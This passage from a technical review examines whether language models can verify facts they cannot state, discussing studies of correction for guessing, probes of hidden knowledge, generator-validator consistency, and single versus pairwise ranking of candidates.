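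For old events with little coverage, the models could neither state nor verify the facts. With more coverage, they could verify facts they couldn't state, and with the most coverage they could do both. They reached the stage of doing both earliest for share prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

These are the averages over the three kinds of fact, with the models set to low reasoning effort. The last column applies the usual correction for guessing to the average of the two verification rates:

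| Model | States the answer | Accepts the right answer | Rejects a wrong answer | Verification, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 0.34 |

The first and last columns nearly match for every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. GPT-5.4, for example, could state 45% of the facts. If it judged answers correctly for only those facts and guessed yes two-thirds of the time on the rest, it would accept 82% of right answers and reject 63% of wrong ones, which fits its results. On average, then, these models' yes/no verdicts give hardly any evidence of knowledge beyond what their own answers show.

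Davidson and colleagues instead subtract generation accuracy from verification accuracy without correcting for guessing, and conclude that the gap is wider in smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. GPT-5.4 Nano has the widest gap by this measure, at 0.39. But a program that never gave an answer in the generation test and always said yes in the verification test would have a gap of 0.50, so the measure can't distinguish a model that recognises facts from one that knows nothing.

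Refusals also affect the comparison. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano often declined to give lottery numbers, which counted as failures to generate, but no model declined to answer a yes/no question.

The averages can hide gaps in particular periods. GPT-5.4 correctly stated 50% of the scores for basketball games from around 2013. If it had known those scores and guessed the rest, its verification accuracy would have been about 75%, but it was 84%. Davidson and colleagues describe two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about one of these games, and Alice is right. If asked about both answers, the model would accept only Alice's about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. It would accept both about 10% of the time and neither about 18%, so its two verdicts would fail to settle more than a quarter of such disputes.

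More reasoning barely changed how many facts the models could state, but it made the OpenAI models more likely to answer yes. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 Mini accepted 91% of right answers, up from 71%, and rejected 43% of wrong ones, down from 54%.

Some biases remained even where coverage was good. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each verified share prices with more than 90% accuracy, but both accepted the same wrong price on 3.0% of the questions, more than three times as often as expected if their errors were independent. Asking a second model is therefore a weaker check than the models' individual accuracy suggests.

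Davidson and colleagues also looked for traces of old answers in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They named the wrong song for a given rank and week, either a random one from the top ten or the one that held the same rank a few weeks earlier or later. The odds that a model rejected the wrong song were about 40% lower for songs from nearby weeks than for random ones, and the effect was strongest one week away. They interpreted this as a milder form of the double yes. It could equally be the ordinary effect of hard negatives, since a song that was third last week is probably still near third this week.

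### Is verification just the easier question?

Verification might come first simply because choosing between two replies is easier than producing a whole name. To guard against this explanation, Davidson and colleagues scored right and wrong proposals about the invented facts equally, so constant yes answers earned no credit. They also added control questions. Some paired an invented name with a real one, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, and others checked whether the invented names were turning up in answers about real things. The control scores stayed close to their original level in all three phases, so the double yes after an update wasn't part of a general drift towards yes.

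Even with the controls, the false statements may be easy to reject. A model can reject Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria because it knows how doctors treat malaria. It could accept the true pairing because it has seen the two strange names together, without having learned that one cures the other. Pairing Hoibalbali with a different invented disease from the training set would be a harder test, but Davidson and colleagues avoided such pairings because they have no clear right answer.

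The controls also cannot show that verification and generation are separate abilities. In the worked calculation, a model with a sensitivity of 1 would get 69% on a balanced yes/no test but rank the right answer first among 1,000 candidates less than 2% of the time. So if both abilities relied on a single memory, a model would pass the yes/no test first as that memory gradually strengthened, and fail at generation first as it faded. This is enough to explain the order in which the models learned and forgot.

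*Mind the Gap*, a 2025 study, found no gap when Qwen-2 models answered Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those models had seen the facts often enough for the gap to close. This explanation fits their own results, but nobody has measured how often Qwen-2 saw the facts.

Questions asked in two directions give better evidence of a real difference. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reverse question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk. Of the facts that the models could complete in their original context, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. With four options to choose from, reverse questions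 were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. If multiple choice merely raised every score, reverse questions would probably have stayed harder. Some of the change could still come from wrong options that were easier to rule out on the reverse questions, or from scores too close to 100% to show a difference.

Verifying an answer isn't always easier than stating it, since a model can state an answer that it rejects when asked whether it is true. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested *model editing*, which changes a small part of a model's weights to replace one fact. In one example, the edit makes the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French". They then asked the edited model whether the full statement was true. Edited with a method called MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B gave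 the new answer 93.4% of the time on one dataset but judged it true only 37.3% of the time.

The edited model may have learned little more than a link between two names, since on the same dataset it also gave the new answer after "is *not*" 72.2% of the time. Davidson and colleagues retrained whole models on varied sentences, which may be why those models accepted their own answers.

### Making answers and verdicts agree

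Some researchers have treated such contradictions as a fault to fix. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) noted that ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They measured how often a model's verdicts agreed with its answers.

If a model were asked only for right answers, it could agree with itself perfectly by calling every answer correct. Li and colleagues therefore asked for a right and a wrong answer to each question. On trivia, the model then saw the two answers in random order and had to pick the one it had given as right. On arithmetic, it judged each answer separately. Chance agreement was 50% in both cases.

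GPT-4's answers and its verdicts on them agreed 76% of the time on average, with 95% agreement on trivia but 62% on puzzles that required changing one number in an equation to reach a target. To improve agreement, Li and colleagues collected a model's answers and verdicts, kept the pairs that agreed, and fine-tuned the model on them, sometimes for several rounds. This raised agreement from 60% to 93% in Alpaca-30B, a weaker open model. Its verdicts also became about six points more accurate, although the training used no answer key. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can give a wrong answer and then confirm it.

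This check covers only the answers a model happens to give. *RankAlign* (2025) sets a stricter standard, that answer probabilities and verdicts should agree across a whole set of candidates. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out a problem with this standard in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*. When asked to name a noble gas, a model will say "helium" far more often than "oganesson", though both are correct. Its answer probabilities reflect how common a word is as well as whether it is right, while a good verdict should be yes for both gases.

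One version of their method, FLORA, corrects for this by also asking the model for a *wrong* answer. For a candidate y,

corrected score = log P(y when asked for a right answer) − log P(y when asked for a wrong answer).

Suppose a model gives "helium" a probability of 0.4 when asked for a noble gas and 0.02 when asked for something that isn't one. The probabilities for "oganesson" are 0.001 and 0.00005. Both ratios are 20, so both words get the same corrected score.

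Rodriguez and colleagues derive the correction from an idealized speaker who never gives an answer it believes to be false. If V is the speaker's probability that y is correct, then P(y when asked for a right answer) equals V times the speaker's average tendency to say y when it believes y is right. P(y when asked for a wrong answer) equals (1 − V) times its average tendency to say y when it believes y is wrong. If the two tendencies are equal, dividing the first probability by the second gives V/(1 − V), the odds of a yes. In the example those odds are 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check whether the tendencies are equal.

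They tested the idea on categories, with questions such as whether a lamp is a kind of furniture. This allows an unusually fair comparison, because they scored answers and verdicts on the same candidates with the same measure:

| Gemma-2-9B on categories | AUC |
|---|---|
| Raw answer probabilities | 66.9% |
| Corrected answer scores | 81.2% |
| Verdicts | 94.9% |

The correction closed about half of the gap without any training. The remaining 14 points can't come from guessing or from the number of candidates, because those were the same for both tests. But the verdict prompt included four solved examples, and the answer prompt had none.

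Rodriguez and colleagues then trained the model to rank its corrected scores in the same order as its verdicts, also using some labeled examples. The AUC of the answer scores rose to 92.3%, and the verdicts stayed about as accurate as before. RankAlign's method did almost as well on categories, with 91.6%. This version of FLORA did not help Gemma-2-9B on writing tasks with detailed instructions. The correlation between the model's answer scores and its verdicts was 0.36 before training and 0.34 after. Another version, which subtracts the log probability of the text without any prompt, raised the correlation to 0.63.

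All these figures measure how well a model orders a fixed set of candidates. Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that the model's most likely answer improved. A model could learn to score "oganesson" correctly and still reply "helium" every time.

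## Building a ranking out of yes/no judgements

Rodriguez and colleagues could rank candidates by a model's yes/no answers because a model assigns a probability to both "yes" and "no" before it replies. A tester with access to these probabilities can ask the same question about every candidate and use the probabilities to sort the candidates.

### Sorting candidates by the probability of a yes

The usual score is

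score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

*Harnessing Pairwise Ranking Prompting Through Sample-Efficient Ranking Distillation* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to rank passages by whether they answer a search query. Dividing by the sum removes the probability that goes to other replies, such as "Correct".

Suppose a tester asks a model about five candidates for the capital of Australia:

| Candidate | P(yes) | P(no) | Score |
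|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Sydney | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Melbourne | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Brisbane | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Perth | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The model's most likely reply is "yes" for every city, so it accepts four false statements and has an accuracy of 20%. But the scores rank Canberra first, which gives a perfect Hits@1. P(yes) alone would have put Sydney first, because the model gave more probability to replies other than "yes" or "no" when asked about Canberra. Wu and colleagues note that P(yes) and P(no) often add up to nearly one in models trained to follow instructions, so dividing by their sum usually makes little difference.

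A threshold of 0.92 would correct all five verdicts, though perhaps not those about another country.

### Four scores for the same answers

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) use ranking to test whether models contain more facts than their outputs show. They define knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and compute K, the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. K resembles AUC, but it only compares answers to the same question.

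The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. These questions have one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, each model gave its most likely answer and 1,000 more sampled at random. For 64% of questions, the model did not produce the answer recorded in Wikidata, so the researchers added it. Another language model labeled each candidate right or wrong.

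Three of the scores use only the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability of producing the answer, and the second adjusts this for length. The third is a truth judgement, in which the model is given the question with a proposed answer and chooses A for correct or B for incorrect. The score is the probability of A divided by the sum of the probabilities of A and B.

The fourth score comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the model as it processes a question and answer to estimate whether the answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions.

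One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. These are Gemma's scores, without the length-adjusted one:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Truth judgement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
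| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of producing an answer orders three of them correctly, the truth judgement orders five, and the probe orders all eight. With a threshold of 0.5, the truth judgement would accept BMW and BMW Group. The probe would reject all six answers, even though it ranks both right ones above all the wrong ones.

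The probe had a higher average K than the other scores for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the next best score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The truth judgement always came second. Asking a model to judge each candidate therefore ranked the answers better than its tendency to produce them did, which is another example of the gap between verification and generation.

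All 1,000 sampled answers were wrong on 56% of the questions. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe still scored it above every wrong one. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because the published totals imply more than 200 different candidates for an average question about a spouse.

This hidden information was hard to use. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the missing right answers to the candidates, but this requires already knowing the right answers.

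### Is the probe reading knowledge or adding it?

The probe had an advantage over the other scores because it was trained on answers labeled right or wrong, and in principle it could have learned facts from those labels. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by removing training questions that overlapped with the test. A simple classifier trained on some people's marriages can also hardly learn whom other people married. It might learn that certain record labels are often the right answer, but it also beat the other scores on spouses, where that kind of shortcut would help little.

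Another check comes from OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested probes on these models in *LUMOS*. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the probes scored 76% and 83% on two sets of facts from the training text, but 51% and 60% on two sets of later events. If the probes had supplied the knowledge themselves, they should have done about as well on the later events. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers had removed every question about later events that any of three OLMo models answered correctly even once in 11 attempts.

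Ye and colleagues also report that the smallest model encoded rare facts with 84% separability but expressed only 54% of them. The size of that gap means little because the first figure is an average probe score, while the second is accuracy on four-option questions, where random guessing would get 25% right.

A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than truth. In *Inside-Out*, the right answers used for training matched Wikidata's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from a sampling setting that makes a model's output more erratic. The probe may therefore have partly learned to recognise well-formed names. When a model never produced the right answer, that answer came from Wikidata and all the wrong answers came from the model, so the difference in form could have helped the probe rank the right answer first. Adding a wrong name from Wikidata, such as somebody else's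 spouse, would test this by showing how often the probe ranks that name first.

Better prompts or some training might also improve the other scores, which could narrow the gap. The researchers used a single prompt for the truth judgement and gave no solved examples. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if an internal score beats *every* score based on output probabilities, but their main comparison included just three such scores.

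Even if a probe detects the right answer, the model may not be using that information. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes this distinction, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly warns that a probe can find real structure without confirming the theory built on it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes, one trained to identify the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The first was right more often than the models, and the second often predicted their choices with over 90% accuracy. So a model can contain information about both the right answer and the option it will choose, which sometimes differ.

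*Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses a control that could help here. It uses the internal states of *other* models to try to predict whether a model will answer correctly. If this works as well as using the model's own states, the probe may be detecting something general, such as how easy the question is.

*Inside-Out* makes a good case that models of this size contain information about the right answers that simple output scores miss. Its stronger claim, that a model can know an answer "perfectly" and never generate it, depends on the probe responding to an answer's truth rather than its form. The researchers did not test larger models because of the cost.

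### One candidate, two candidates or a whole list

So far, the model has judged each candidate separately. A tester can also show two candidates and ask which is better, or show several and ask for a sorted list.

Researchers have compared these methods most thoroughly on search results. A conventional search program finds 100 passages for a query, and a language model reorders them. The usual measure, nDCG@10, adds up the relevance of the first ten passages, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

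Long, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Zero-Shot Pointwise Ranking with LLMs through Post-Aggregated Global Context Information*, compared all three methods on two sets of TREC search queries and eight varied BEIR collections. The single method used the probability of "yes". The list method, RankGPT, moved through the 100 passages step by step, sorting a few at a time.

| Model | TREC, single | TREC, pairs | TREC, list | BEIR, single | BEIR, pairs | BEIR, list |
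|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.640 | 0.642 | 0.648 | 0.412 | 0.459 | 0.467 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.661 | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.448 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.677 | 0.712 | 0.706 | 0.473 | 0.505 | 0.504 |

Both kinds of comparison beat single scoring for every model, though only slightly for the smallest one on TREC. However, single scoring takes only 100 model calls per query, while the list method takes 245. Comparing pairs takes 9,900, because the model sees every pair in both orders in case it favors the passage shown first. Wu and colleagues found a similar advantage with Google's PaLM 2-L, which scored 0.737 when judging single passages and 0.762 when comparing pairs.

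Comparing candidates in pairs would not change the ranking for the imaginary model in the worked calculation, because each candidate has one fixed score. Real models probably gain from pairwise comparison because judging candidates separately requires a consistent scale. A passage that seems relevant on its own may look weak next to a better one.

Long and colleagues tested this idea by comparing every passage with the same reference text, built from sentences in the ten passages that the search program ranked highest. This took only 100 calls, plus the work of building the text. With Flan-UL2, the method scored 0.710 on TREC, almost as high as making all 9,900 comparisons, and 0.490 on BEIR, about halfway between scoring passages singly and comparing them in pairs. Much of the benefit of comparing pairs may come from having a common standard, although the reference text also gave the model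 extra information about the topic.

Training can also improve single scoring. Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, to score passages one at a time. It reached 0.695 when it learned from PaLM 2-L's single scores and 0.769 when it learned from PaLM 2-L's choices between pairs. They trained each version only once and tested on a fifth of their 226 queries, so small differences between the systems mean little, but this difference of 0.074 is large.

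### Where single scores did as well or better

In social science, comparison had no such advantage. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked models to rate texts for fear of immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. The single method used a scale from 1 to 9. Instead of taking the model's most likely number, the researchers averaged all nine, weighted by probability:

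score = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s), for s = 1 to 9.

With only two possible ratings, 1 for yes and 0 for no, this becomes the yes/no formula from the start of the section.

The next table shows how closely each method's ranking matched a human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Each prompt included five solved examples.

| Model | Fear, single | Fear, pairs | Negativity, single | Negativity, pairs | Grandstanding, single | Grandstanding, pairs |
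|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

Scoring items one at a time matched or beat comparing them in pairs every time, even though the human ranking came from paired comparisons. This result depended on the weighted average. When Licht and colleagues used only the number a model gave, comparing pairs worked better because the numbers bunched together. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, rated most of the advertisements either 1 or 8, which left many of them tied.

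The two fields probably disagree partly because a choice of nine ratings carries more information than a choice of yes or no. Long and colleagues' results give some support to this. When Flan-UL2 rated passages from 0 to 4 instead of answering yes or no, its BEIR score rose from 0.473 to 0.488, closing nearly half the gap to the score for pairs, but its TREC score didn't change. The five examples may also have given the social-science models a common standard, much like the reference text. Also, nDCG@10 counts only the top ten places, while the social-science study compared whole rankings.

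The models in the social-science study made far fewer comparisons per text, but this is a less likely explanation because doubling the number of pairs for the immigration texts made little difference.

Comparing texts in pairs was sometimes a better way to measure *how far apart* they were. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the typical error on grandstanding was 0.19 with pairs and 0.29 with single scores.

Single scoring also depends on probabilities that companies don't always disclose, while pairs and lists need only the written reply. OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned only the 20 most likely next tokens, and in most settings, more than 90% of texts were missing a probability for at least one of the nine ratings. Licht and colleagues also avoided asking for reasoning before the rating, because earlier work had found that this can distort the probabilities.

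### When preferences go round in a circle

Giving each answer a single score always produces a consistent order, apart from ties, but choosing between pairs of answers may not. A model can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and no ranking of the three agrees with all of those choices.

Suppose a model compares the five Australian cities in pairs. Canberra beats the other four, and Perth loses to all of them. But Sydney beats Melbourne, Melbourne beats Brisbane, and Brisbane beats Sydney. Five cities form ten groups of three, and one of these groups is cyclic. A standard measure, the *coefficient of consistency*, compares the number of cyclic groups with the largest number possible:

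coefficient = 1 − cyclic groups / maximum.

The maximum for five candidates is 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Canberra still comes first, because the cycle involves only wrong answers.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured such cycles in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models decided which of two households seeking help with homelessness was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. Across three sets of households and one of 500 patients, the reported coefficients were between about 0.79 and 0.93. For sets this large, the share of cyclic groups is roughly (1 − coefficient) / 4, or between 2% and 5%, compared with 25% for coin flips.

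They also built each ranking twice, from separate random samples of the pairs, and measured how well the two versions agreed. Llama had the fewest cycles in all four sets, but Qwen's rankings agreed best. This is possible because a model can repeat the same circular choices every time. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, Qwen's lead was only about 0.001 in two of the sets.

Some of the cycles may come from the way the researchers asked the questions. They showed the two cases in random order, so a model that tends to pick whichever case comes first would make some choices based on order alone.

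Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cyclic groups stayed about the same as the number of cases grew. This would have happened whatever the pattern of errors, because they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets from the full set, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of cyclic groups as the whole. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the language models' errors follow a different pattern from those in a standard mathematical model. In that model, each case has a fixed strength, close rivals are hard to tell apart, and the share falls towards zero as the number of cases grows.

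A high coefficient doesn't mean a ranking is right. If a model always chose the older patient, its choices would contain no cycles, provided no two patients were the same age.
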